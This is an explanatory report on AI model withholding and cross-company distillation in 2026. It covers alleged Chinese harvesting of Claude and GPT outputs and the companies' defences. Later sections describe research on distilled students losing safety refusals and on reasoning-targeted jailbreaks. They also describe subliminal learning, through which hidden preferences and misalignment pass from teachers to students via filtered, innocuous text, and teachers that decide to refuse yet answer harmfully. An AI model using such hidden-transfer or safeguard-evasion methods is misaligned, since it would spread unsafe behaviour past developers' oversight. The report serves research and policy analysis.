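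Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public on June 9. An older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers requests that touch on certain sensitive topics. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The topics include hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), and *Behold Mythos!* adds requests about building cutting-edge AI. The company changed course within days, after critics objected that it was quietly downgrading some requests (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A small group of organisations uses the same underlying model with fewer restrictions, under the name Claude Mythos 5.

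Governments can restrict access too. On June 12 the White House barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign-born employees, so the company disabled both models for everyone. It later restored them.

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that the company's safeguards were not yet strong enough to prevent misuse. Anthropic also delayed its own staff's full use of one frontier model, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of users, and that in late September it halted the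 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns.

Both companies also use stronger models internally than the ones they sell, and some of the autumn's mathematical proofs came from these internal models. The strongest capabilities are therefore more concentrated than they appear from a ranking of public models.

One effect of withholding a model is that the public waits longer for its capabilities. If a company finishes a model in January and releases it in July, most people wait six months. If the company never releases it and a downloadable model matches it the following January, they wait twelve months. With Mythos Preview and Fable 5, the general public waited nine weeks longer than the selected partners. The public will keep waiting for the hacking abilities that Fable 5's safeguards block until another available model has them.

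Withholding a model also prevents other developers from using it as a teacher. If the developer of the downloadable model in the example needed six months of work with text from the leader's model, moving the release from July to October would delay its own model from January to April. Three months is the longest delay to expect, since the developer could use the extra time for its own research or for training on other models. In earlier experiments, somewhat weaker models were often equally good teachers for small students. A short delay would therefore slow followers only a little, but over several years they would run out of teachers that were still much better than their own models.

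Companies can also make a released model less useful for training other models. Fable 5's handling of distillation requests is one example. Another is that Anthropic returns at most a summary of the model's reasoning, as it explains to developers. Anthropic's own researchers do not face these limits and can use a withheld model to train smaller ones. If Anthropic then sells those smaller models, some of the withheld capability may still reach outsiders through the models' outputs.

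### The case for and against concentration

Compute is the leaders' most secure advantage, because rivals cannot copy it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year, and better algorithms yield a two- to sixfold gain each year. A follower whose compute stays constant gets only the gains from algorithms, and only some of those if the best algorithms need large training runs. Mertens and colleagues infer that no company or country is likely to stay at the frontier without superior access to compute.

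The same figures support the view that any fixed level of capability spreads over time, since even the follower keeps improving. That lowers prices and lets more people use AI, but, as Mertens and colleagues point out, it also makes AI cheaper for malicious users. Concentrated compute has the advantage that governments can find and supervise a few very large data centres more easily than thousands of small ones. *The Closing Window* warns that this form of control would fail if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

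Techniques are easier to copy than data centres, and copying them could save followers a lot of money. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' spending on final training runs with their total spending on research and development compute.

| Company | Research and development compute | Share spent on final training runs |
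|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The companies spent most of the money on experiments, synthetic data and models they never released. A follower that already knows what works can skip many of the experiments, so final runs should make up a larger share of its spending. MiniMax fits this prediction, though the share it spent on final runs falls to about 12% without its video models. Z.ai, also a Chinese company, does not fit. Three companies are too few to show how much followers save, but OpenAI's budget shows how much a leader may have to spend to find out what works.

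Secrecy protects that investment, and companies would have less reason to invest without some protection. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic now trains its most sensitive models on restricted computers and plans to move more of its research there to guard its algorithmic secrets. But secrecy also keeps safety methods and evidence of danger from outsiders, unless companies publish them separately. As a partial remedy, Amodei has proposed giving independent evaluators the same access as employees.

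Restricted access has the clearest safety benefit. Project Glasswing gave defenders two months to find and repair flaws before the public could use a model of that class, and safeguards can stop the most dangerous requests from reaching the strongest models. A developer can no longer limit access or enforce safeguards once it has published a model's weights.

Restricted access disadvantages everyone outside the selected group, including small software companies and researchers, who also have systems to defend but little say in who gets access. Blocking distillation and help with building AI serves the public, but it also protects Anthropic from competitors. A company can still use a model in its own research while holding back its release. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, expects research to continue at much the same speed while companies withhold new capabilities, according to Outlook India's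 *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. In that case, the gap between what the companies have and what the public has would grow. Anthropic's only direct limit on such internal use so far is a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help develop the next one.

Access is also the hardest advantage for a single company to keep. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so one company's restrictions protect the public only until a rival releases a similar model. If they all restricted access, the protection would last until Chinese developers caught up, which Amodei estimates would take six to twelve months. Amodei made that estimate when Chinese companies could still distill American models.

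## How much distillation between rival companies explains

Chinese AI companies have much less compute than the American leaders, but their best models are only months behind. American companies say one reason is unauthorised distillation, in which a rival trains on their models' outputs against the terms of use. If distillation explains much of the catching up, Chinese progress should slow once American companies protect their models better. The evidence mainly concerns companies with less compute, rather than small models. Most of these companies release open-weight models, but the best ones are far too large to count as small.

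### The allegations and the denials

Anthropic made its first detailed accusation of distillation in February 2026. According to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had over 16 million exchanges (each a request and the model's response) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It identified the companies from network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from industry partners that had seen the same activity. It concluded that the rapid advances of Chinese companies depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models.

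The numbers were far larger in September. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) names seven Chinese companies and gives counts for five, which add up to about 190 million exchanges.

| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September count | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million | May to July | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
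| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | Reasoning, agentic work, coding |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Reasoning |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | Reasoning, hacking skills |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 0.4 million | 20 days in March and April | Coding sessions |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | None given | Agentic coding, tool use |

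The seventh company, SenseTime, allegedly bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. The counts cover different periods, so they are not a ranking of how much each company distilled. DeepSeek averaged over 860,000 exchanges a day during two weeks, more than three times Moonshot's daily average over three months.

Many of these exchanges also served purposes other than collecting answers to train on. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected. Alibaba used Claude to help build its training systems. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them.

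OpenAI has given smaller figures. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, describes an effort, begun in early July, to obtain its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI counted 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users on July 24 and 25, and found related activity by over 15,000 users, as reported in The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. OpenAI attributed a core part of the effort to people associated with Moonshot, but could not tell whether a single organisation was behind all of it. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, points out that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot.

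On November 20, OpenAI also attributed some attempts to copy its models' internal reasoning to DeepSeek, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the company was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and that the activity had increased significantly over the summer.

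The US government has backed the companies' claims. In April, a White House office concluded that foreign entities, mainly in China, were distilling American models on an industrial scale. On September 8, three US security agencies made a similar accusation against six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to The Next Web.

Moonshot denied in July that it had made Kimi K3 by distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's claims. Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China had threatened countermeasures if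 the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

Outsiders cannot check most of this, because only the American companies have the account records. Those companies compete with the ones they accuse, and Anthropic also uses the allegations to argue for export controls on chips. Still, Anthropic and OpenAI both named Moonshot and DeepSeek, and Anthropic's accusations are detailed enough that a false one would be risky. There is therefore fairly good evidence that Chinese companies used American models heavily. There is much less evidence that their progress depends on it, because account records don't show how much the collected data improved their models.

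There is some evidence in Chinese models that their developers trained them on text from American models. Hindustan Times reports that the Chinese models measurably resemble American ones and sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. But text from American models is all over the public internet, where any developer may collect it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) even mentions suggestions that Anthropic trained on text from DeepSeek's models.

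### How much text this is

In Interconnects, Lambert estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected about 150 to 400 billion tokens through the exchanges alleged in February, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites an Epoch AI estimate that DeepSeek fine-tuned its R1 model on about 6.4 billion tokens. (The smaller models distilled from R1 trained on about 4 billion.) The alleged total is thus about 23 to 63 times as large as R1's fine-tuning data.

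CNAS adds that even a third of the collected tokens would exceed R1's data by "orders of magnitude". A third is 50 to 133 billion tokens, 8 to 21 times R1's data, which is closer to one order of magnitude. The companies' shares were also very unequal. By Lambert's method, MiniMax would have collected 130 to 325 billion tokens, but DeepSeek only 1.5 to 3.8 billion, less than it used to fine-tune R1. Lambert judged in February that this would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. That judgement does not cover the 12.1 million exchanges of July, about 80 times as many.

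If the exchanges in the September report were equally long, they would contain 1.9 to 4.7 trillion tokens. Alibaba's share would be 1.5 to 3.8 trillion, and the top of that range is close to the 4 trillion tokens Xiaomi used for the whole middle stage of training MiMo-V2-Flash.

The amount of useful training text is probably much smaller than the total exchanged. Each new request in a long coding session normally repeats the earlier conversation, so adding up the exchanges counts the same text many times. Developers also discard poor answers and use many tokens to refine data they already have. Training on more text does not always produce a better student model.

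Even so, the quantities are large enough to matter. Lambert thought the February amount could meaningfully improve a model's later training, and compared it with the 20 billion tokens used to fine-tune Olmo 3. Anthropic says that in its own research it got significant gains in agentic work, coding and reasoning from fewer exchanges than the companies collected, but it has not published the size of those gains.

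Anthropic also says Alibaba used the material to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. The first Qwen3.5 models came out in February, before the 151 million exchanges took place, so those exchanges could have helped only later releases. Anthropic does not mention Qwen3.8, the family that includes the strong small model released in August. Some of Claude's ability may have reached that model through larger Qwen models, but no published evidence shows this.

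### Three ways to make up for less compute

Epoch AI roughly estimated the effect in April 2026, when it asked whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute could keep up. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A company with that little compute can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods or train on the leaders' outputs. Each of these narrows the gap only if it helps that company more than it helps the leaders.

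Epoch AI doubts that followers can invent better methods faster than the leaders. Scarce compute does encourage followers to try risky ideas that could save a lot of it, and DeepSeek has produced several important methods. But the leaders can run more experiments, pay researchers more and benefit more from methods that work best at large scale. OpenAI and Google, which both have plenty of compute, developed the transformer-based language model and the reasoning model.

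Copying methods is easier once someone has shown that they work. Working from few published details, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. But leaders can also copy from followers, especially when the followers publish their models and methods. Followers also need time to train a new model after learning of a method, and the leaders keep improving in the meantime.

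Training on a leader's outputs is the only one of the three that clearly helps followers more. Epoch AI's evidence for the size of the effect is mixed:

- DeepSeek's R1 students reached scores on GPQA Diamond that would otherwise have taken several times as much pretraining compute. On MATH the saving was a factor of a hundred or more.
- Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so the sixfold saving is an upper limit.
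- OpenAI's mini models run so fast that they probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, but users preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time.

These comparisons measure different savings (in compute, text or parameters), and the mini models do worse on factual knowledge. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation can let a follower match a model trained with several times as much compute, but not one trained with ten times as much. That guess is for broad ability, and a company that wants only one narrow skill could save much more.

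The guess can be converted roughly into time. Ho and colleagues estimate that four times the compute adds about 5.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the frontier has been gaining about 14 points a year. In the table, "several times" means four times.

| Follower with a tenth of the leader's compute | Remaining gap in effective compute | Points behind | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
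| Without distillation | 10-fold | 9.2 | 7.9 |
| With distillation | 2.5-fold | 3.7 | 3.1 |

Distillation would then save the follower almost five months, though this is only a rough figure.

Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington gives a similar estimate. Khan estimates that the gap between American and Chinese models could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times, which puts the current gap at three to six months. On those figures, distillation could be narrowing the gap by nearly three to six months. The article does not explain Khan's method, so the agreement between the two estimates is weak support for either.

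An effect of this size would be large compared with the lag, but it would explain only a small part of what the models can do. A Chinese company that fell from five months behind the frontier to ten would still match the best models from ten months earlier, and would have done so mostly with its own chips, researchers and data.

### The argument from reinforcement learning

Lambert and Beren Millidge, a researcher at the American AI company Zyphra, think even these estimates exaggerate the effect. They argue that the strongest models now get much of their ability from reinforcement learning. A model has to learn from its own attempts there, and producing those attempts takes most of the compute. A follower therefore has to build the training tasks and pay for the computation itself.

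On this view, distilled text mainly prepares a model for that stage. Lambert explains in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distillation helps most when a company enters a new field, such as the physics tested by CritPt, a benchmark on which American models are far ahead. Distillation mattered more when imitating examples accounted for most of a model's improvement after pretraining, and Lambert expects its importance to keep falling. Timing also limits how much distillation can explain, since Claude Fable 5 came out in June, probably too late to have been a teacher for GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3.

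Beren Millidge adds that distilled text is convenient but not essential. DeepSeek showed with R1-Zero that a large model could learn to reason through reinforcement learning alone, though less efficiently. American companies pay human experts in mathematics, medicine and finance to write worked solutions, and Chinese companies could hire their own experts if they lost access to Claude. Chinese companies use American models because these are much cheaper and easier to work with than people. Millidge says Zyphra distils for the same reason, which gives Millidge useful experience of the practice but also an interest in defending it.

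The first of two good replies to this argument is that distilled text passes on the results of the leader's reinforcement learning. American companies spend more than half their compute on reinforcement learning and related methods, up from 5% in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times. A student model trained on the resulting answers can skip part of the trial and error. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student model did far better than a copy trained only by reinforcement learning, though a large model might benefit less.

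The other reply is that rivals can use a frontier model for more than its answers. Millidge thinks the main difficulties in reinforcement learning are getting varied tasks and checking results reliably. Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers for such training, and that Zhipu used it to write tasks and to test and filter data. These uses would help with both difficulties. Lambert answers that AI graders are unreliable and that the number of exchanges was very small. The number was small for the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic first attributed to DeepSeek, but nobody has published how many of the later millions were for grading.

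OpenAI tested part of the disagreement in an experiment described in its *Combatting adversarial distillation*. The company trained copies of the same pretrained student model on a stronger model's work. Some students saw the stronger model's exact reasoning traces, while others saw only what ordinary users see: final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use. After supervised fine-tuning, students trained on the exact traces usually did better on tests of hacking skill. After further reinforcement learning, OKDIARIO reports, they did better only when allowed the most computation tested, and the other students did better at lower levels.

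Reinforcement learning removed much of the advantage of seeing the traces, as Lambert and Millidge would expect. But both groups had learned from the teacher, so the experiment does not show how well a student would do without one. The experiment also suggests that hiding a model's reasoning may protect less than companies hope, because a student can still learn a great deal from the visible answers. OpenAI, however, concludes that protecting the traces can limit the transfer of hacking skills.

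### Why observation cannot settle it

CNAS explains that measuring the effect of distillation directly would require training the same Chinese model twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled text and once without. A researcher would need the Chinese company's starting model, its private data and the distilled text, whose records are spread among several American companies. No outside analyst has any of these. Each test would cost hundreds of millions of dollars at today's scale, and the result might soon be out of date because companies keep finding new uses for a teacher model.

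We can't learn much about distillation's role by comparing finished models. Chinese models are closer to American ones in software engineering than on abstract puzzles. Distillation would produce this pattern if engineering skill is easier to copy, but the same pattern would appear if Chinese companies put their limited compute into the skills that customers pay for.

CNAS therefore relies mostly on indirect evidence. It argues that capable companies in a very competitive market would be making "a remarkable strategic error" if distillation were not worthwhile. It also cites a Fudan University researcher who urged Chinese companies to stop relying on shortcuts, and notes that China's industry for producing expert training data is less developed.

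The companies' behaviour shows that distillation is worth its cost to them, but that cost may be low. If distillation is much cheaper than hiring experts or buying chips, a company would do it even for a small improvement. The underdeveloped data industry is also ambiguous evidence, because companies have little need to pay experts while a cheaper source is available. Even Wildeford and Bearman, who recommend sanctions against the companies involved, call the size of the transfer "unclear and disputed" in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*.

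### The autumn clampdown as a test

Cutting off rivals' access to the models they distill from would provide better evidence, and American companies began doing this in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic said on October 12 that new safeguards had cut the data distillers harvested by about 90% to 99%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that the company had banned tens of thousands of accounts and blocked trillions of tokens of traffic. The measures may cost Anthropic 5–7% of its revenue.

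OpenAI released better-protected models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, on November 17. In its own tests, attempts to obtain hidden reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

If distillation matters as much as Khan and Anthropic believe, the lag of Chinese models should grow toward twice its present length, starting with agentic work and coding, which the companies targeted most. If Lambert and Millidge are right, the lag should hardly change, except perhaps in new fields where American models are the only good teachers.

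Chinese companies still had access to frontier models in late October. The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot used GPT-6 Astra heavily. Anthropic's restrictions had pushed them toward OpenAI, whose defences were looser, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026). The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models* summarises the claim that two October releases, Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 1017, benefited. The Information's report relied on anonymous sources, and neither company immediately responded to questions about it.

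If the report is correct, the test began in mid-November at the earliest. A lag cannot grow by more than one month per month, so even if Chinese progress had stopped completely, the lag would have grown by less than three weeks by early December, which is too little to detect. If Chinese companies continued at half the frontier's speed, a lag of five months would take ten months to double. The effect may also start late, because the companies can still train on text they collected earlier.

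The switch to OpenAI's model shows that Chinese companies wanted a replacement for Claude. Like their earlier behaviour, this is evidence that distillation is worth doing, but it fits both views of how much distillation contributes.

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, provides a more direct comparison. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July that the company would not use distillation to improve its models, and acknowledged that this was causing it to fall behind. His reason was that distillation can at best keep closing the gap with the leaders and makes it difficult to overtake them. His acknowledgement is some evidence that distillation matters, but it is one executive's judgement, known through a Chinese technology blog, and the published accounts do not include how far ByteDance fell behind.

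Other changes could hide the result. If Anthropic's pause in releasing new models slows the public frontier, Chinese models could appear to catch up even while their own progress slows. Chinese companies may also gain or lose compute. Analysts will therefore need to track how fast Chinese models improve as well as how far they lag, and compare the companies that distilled heavily with those that did not.

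### Why better defences may not be enough

A reduction of 90% or even 99% can leave a large amount of text. A 90% cut to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would leave 15 million, almost as many as Anthropic attributed to all three companies in February. A 99% cut would leave 1.5 million, or roughly 15 to 38 billion tokens at Lambert's rates, still more than DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. The remaining text may be less useful, since the new safeguards mainly protect reasoning traces. Anthropic has said that the measures may not remain effective.

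Strong defences at one company can also lead rivals to distil from less protected models. Anthropic says that Zhipu gave up on collecting hacking skills from Claude Fable 5 and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, because Zhipu considered their safeguards weaker. Protection therefore depends on the least protected model that is good enough to be a teacher, which earlier experiments showed does not have to be the strongest model.

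*Countering Model Distillation* (2026), by the American research organisation RAND, argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to change the incentives to distil. They can make distillation more expensive or lower the quality of the resulting models, but distillation may remain attractive. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, reaches the same conclusion about the companies' defences so far. Both say government action is needed.

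Chinese companies have a particularly strong incentive to distill because they cannot buy all the chips they want. Paying for access to an American model lets them use American chips, which is why Lambert describes distillation as a shortcut to more compute. Tighter export controls would make that shortcut more valuable, but would also leave Chinese companies with less compute to train on the outputs they collect.

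CNAS recommends sanctions on the services that resell access, and on Chinese developers if they continue. It also wants clearer rules to let American companies share warning signs without breaking competition or privacy law. These measures could make distillation harder than any single company could, but resellers can reappear under new names and often operate where enforcement is weak. Lambert doubts that anyone can fully prevent distillation while companies sell access to their best models.

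Stopping distillation could also have a drawback for the United States. Hindustan Times suggests that distillation may be better for America than Chinese companies learning to reach the frontier on their own. As long as they depend on American models, they will slow down when American companies do, which makes it less risky for the United States to delay development for safety. This argument holds only if Chinese companies depend heavily on American models. If Lambert and Millidge are right, Chinese companies could continue at nearly the same speed while American ones waited.

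## What distilled models inherit besides capability

Estimates of what rivals gain from distillation mostly concern useful skills. A distilled model can also gain dangerous skills, lose its teacher's safeguards, or pick up habits that appear nowhere in its training text. Most of the evidence for these effects comes from small open-weight models, because outside researchers can train and inspect them.

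### Dangerous skills from harmless examples

A company can refuse to help with cyberattacks and still sell answers to ordinary programming questions. Training on those answers may make a student model better at attacks, because finding a flaw takes much the same skill whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it. OpenAI's November 2026 study of reasoning traces examined this kind of transfer. The teacher model did programming and defensive security tasks, according to OKDIARIO, and OpenAI then tested the student models on cybersecurity benchmarks.

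Student models trained on the teacher's exact traces, rather than only on the output customers see, kept an advantage after reinforcement learning only when allowed the most computation tested. The traces may teach students to work at greater length, which would help only when they have enough computation to do so, though the results don't establish this.

The study measures how much the traces add, not how much hacking skill passes through the visible answers alone. But its choice of tasks shows why removing harmful answers is a weak defence, since a company would also have to hide the harmless work its customers pay for. OpenAI has the same concern about biology, where a student model that learned from legitimate research could help someone develop a pathogen if it lacked the teacher's safeguards.

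### Why safeguards stay behind

Some safeguards are separate programs on the company's servers. OpenAI, for example, uses classifiers to check its models' inputs and outputs, and looks for suspicious patterns across accounts. A student cannot inherit these programs, because they are not part of the teacher. Other safeguards are refusals that the developer trained into the model. A student can learn to refuse, but a training set of mathematics and programming solutions contains few examples of refusals.

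DeepSeek's training of R1 included reinforcement learning for safety, using a reward model trained on 106,000 prompts labelled safe or unsafe. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found no documented safety training of this kind for the smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. Alibaba also trained Qwen3-8B without the reinforcement learning it gave that model's much larger teacher. Developers can still train safeguards into small models. OpenAI trained its small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b to reason about written safety rules, then rewarded it for following them.

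Researchers usually measure refusals by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares distilled reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they started from, using a safety score equal to 1 minus this rate. It also scores answers to legitimate requests, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score.

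Distillation can weaken refusals that the student's starting model already had. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) reports that simple distillation of reasoning systematically made models less safe in its tests, whether or not they wrote out their reasoning before answering. The extra reasoning at answer time is therefore not the only cause.

Reasoning can still affect how well a model resists attacks. For Qwen3-32B, it roughly tripled the attack success rate on one set of harmful requests when the attacker added instructions aimed at the reasoning, but it made the model more resistant when the attacker supplied the beginning of the model's answer. A single refusal rate can hide such differences.

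Adding a teacher's safe answers to the training data does not always repair the damage. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) examined the traces used to train students that still gave harmful answers. In some, the teacher never recognised that the request was harmful. In others, it hesitated, added dangerous details while explaining the risk, or concluded that it should refuse and then answered anyway. Even mild hesitation, which is harmless in itself and hard for a safety classifier to detect, could lead to unsafe behaviour in the student.

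Training a model on answers from another model family can make it safer but worse at reasoning. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), one of DeepSeek's distilled models gained 25.3% in safety from training on Qwen3-8B's answers, but reasoning got notably worse whenever a model from either family was trained on the other's answers. *ThinkSafe* instead proposes telling a model that a prompt is harmful, having it write a refusal, and training it on that refusal without the hint. The model keeps its reasoning ability because it is trained on its own text. Developers can therefore restore refusals fairly simply, but those who don't want refusals can skip this step.

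### Traits hidden in numbers

In these cases, students learn what their examples show and miss what the examples leave out. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described an exception called subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a trait from text with no apparent connection to it. *Nature* published a version of the work in 2026. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the experiment as follows:

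1. The researchers give the teacher a standing instruction, called a system prompt, that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of random-looking three-digit numbers.
3. A program discards every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. The researchers fine-tune a student on the remaining lists without showing it the instruction about cats. The student starts as the same model as the teacher.
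5. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

A student model trained on number sequences from a teacher that prefers cats often names the cat as its favorite animal. Cloud and colleagues found this effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and, for some animals, in Alibaba's small Qwen2.5 7B. Students also became misaligned when trained on numbers, code or reasoning traces from misaligned teachers, which give harmful or deceptive answers.

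Cloud and colleagues explain this by the starting parameters that the two models share. In simplified form, suppose the student starts with parameters θ₀ and the teacher has parameters θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, the two models' outputs then differ by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how each output responds to each parameter. One training step toward the teacher's outputs changes the student by

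δ = η · JᵀJΔ

where η is the step size. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

Δ · δ = η · |JΔ|²

The dot product of the student's step and the teacher's change cannot be negative, so the step moves the student toward the teacher or at right angles to the teacher's change, whatever the training text is about.

A hypothetical model with two parameters, a and b, shows how a trait can pass through unrelated outputs. Its output about numbers is a + b, and its output about cats is b. The original model has a = 1 and b = 1. Training it to prefer cats produces a teacher with b = 1.2, which also raises the number output from 2.0 to 2.2. Two students then train only to produce a number output of 2.2, and each step changes a and b by the same amount.

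| Student | Parameters before | Parameters after | Cat output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the original model | a = 1.0, b = 1.0 | a = 1.1, b = 1.1 | Rises from 1.0 to 1.1 |
| Different model | a = 0.6, b = 1.8 | a = 0.5, b = 1.7 | Falls from 1.8 to 1.7 |

The copy acquires half of the teacher's change without being trained on a cat output. The other student matches the same number but moves away from the preference. In a real model, the guarantee holds only for small changes and does not predict how strong the inherited trait will be.

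### When the effect appears

Nief and colleagues doubted that subliminal learning was a general effect. They attributed it to LoRA, an inexpensive kind of fine-tuning that freezes the original parameters W₀ and adds a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

B and A are thin matrices, α sets the size of the correction, and the rank r limits how many independent directions the correction can have. The team found the effect at middle ranks but not after full fine-tuning, which changes every parameter.

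The effect also depended on the system prompt. In one case, the researchers used a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT while fine-tuning a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves. When asked about animals under the same prompt, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers, compared with 0.9% under the usual Qwen prompt.

Later experiments contradicted the claim about LoRA. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) tuned the learning rate, the size of each training step, separately for every rank in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. The effect was strongest at the lowest rank and declined steadily as rank increased. With 25,800 number sequences, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. Full fine-tuning also passed on the preference, but it needed far more data. Penalties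 that kept the student close to its starting point also strengthened the effect.

Feng and colleagues suggest that such limits favour simple solutions. A student free to change in many ways can learn the patterns in the numbers directly, but for a constrained student, adopting the preference that produced them may be simpler. Inheritance therefore doesn't require LoRA, but common ways of limiting how far a model changes can increase it.

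Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer a related account in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A steering vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that researchers can add to change its behaviour. The system prompt acts much like a steering vector, which the student learns to reproduce. This explains why preferences for only some animals transfer, since those that a steering vector could not induce did not pass through numbers either.

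Some of the signal in the teacher's seemingly uninformative numbers can come from how often it uses each one. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced the teacher's sequences with numbers drawn at random, keeping only how often the teacher had used each number at the start of an answer. This preserved 40–92% of the effect in very small Pythia models but only 5–36% in the larger OLMo models, so most of the signal in the OLMo models depended on something else, such as the order of the numbers or their match with the prompt.

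A student may also acquire a different trait from its teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) gave teachers preferences for 30 colours and found that a preference for one colour could appear in the student as a preference for another, and that the colours formed clusters.

### Harmful behaviour through filtered text

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested whether harmful behaviour passes from teacher to student in the same way as a preference for a favourite animal. They fine-tuned teachers to give bad answers in one narrow area, such as medical advice. The teachers then answered ordinary requests on many topics, and an AI judge removed any answer that seemed misaligned. The students began as copies of the original, well-behaved model.

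The table gives the share of misaligned answers from Llama 3.1 8B students. The original model's rate was 6.7%, and the teachers' was 83.3%.

| Training method | Ordinary requests | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Matching the teacher's probabilities on its answers | 71.5% | 31.8% |

The high rates for ordinary requests may partly reflect hints that the judge missed. Mathematics leaves less room for such hints, and the rates there were much lower, even with over six times as many examples, but still well above the original model's rate. When the training text was the correct solutions supplied with the problems, and the teacher provided only probabilities, the rate was 21.8%. Filtering could not have removed the signal there, because the teacher had not written the text.

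Misalignment can also pass from teacher to student in on-policy distillation, where the student writes the text and the teacher only grades it. In tests on Qwen3-14B, removing the student's misaligned answers before each update did not change the final rate of misaligned answers. Developers commonly use on-policy distillation to merge several specialist models into one student. The specialists and the student start as copies of the same model, which is the condition under which hidden transfer is strongest. A specialist that learned an unwanted behavior during reinforcement learning could therefore pass it on through unrelated prompts.

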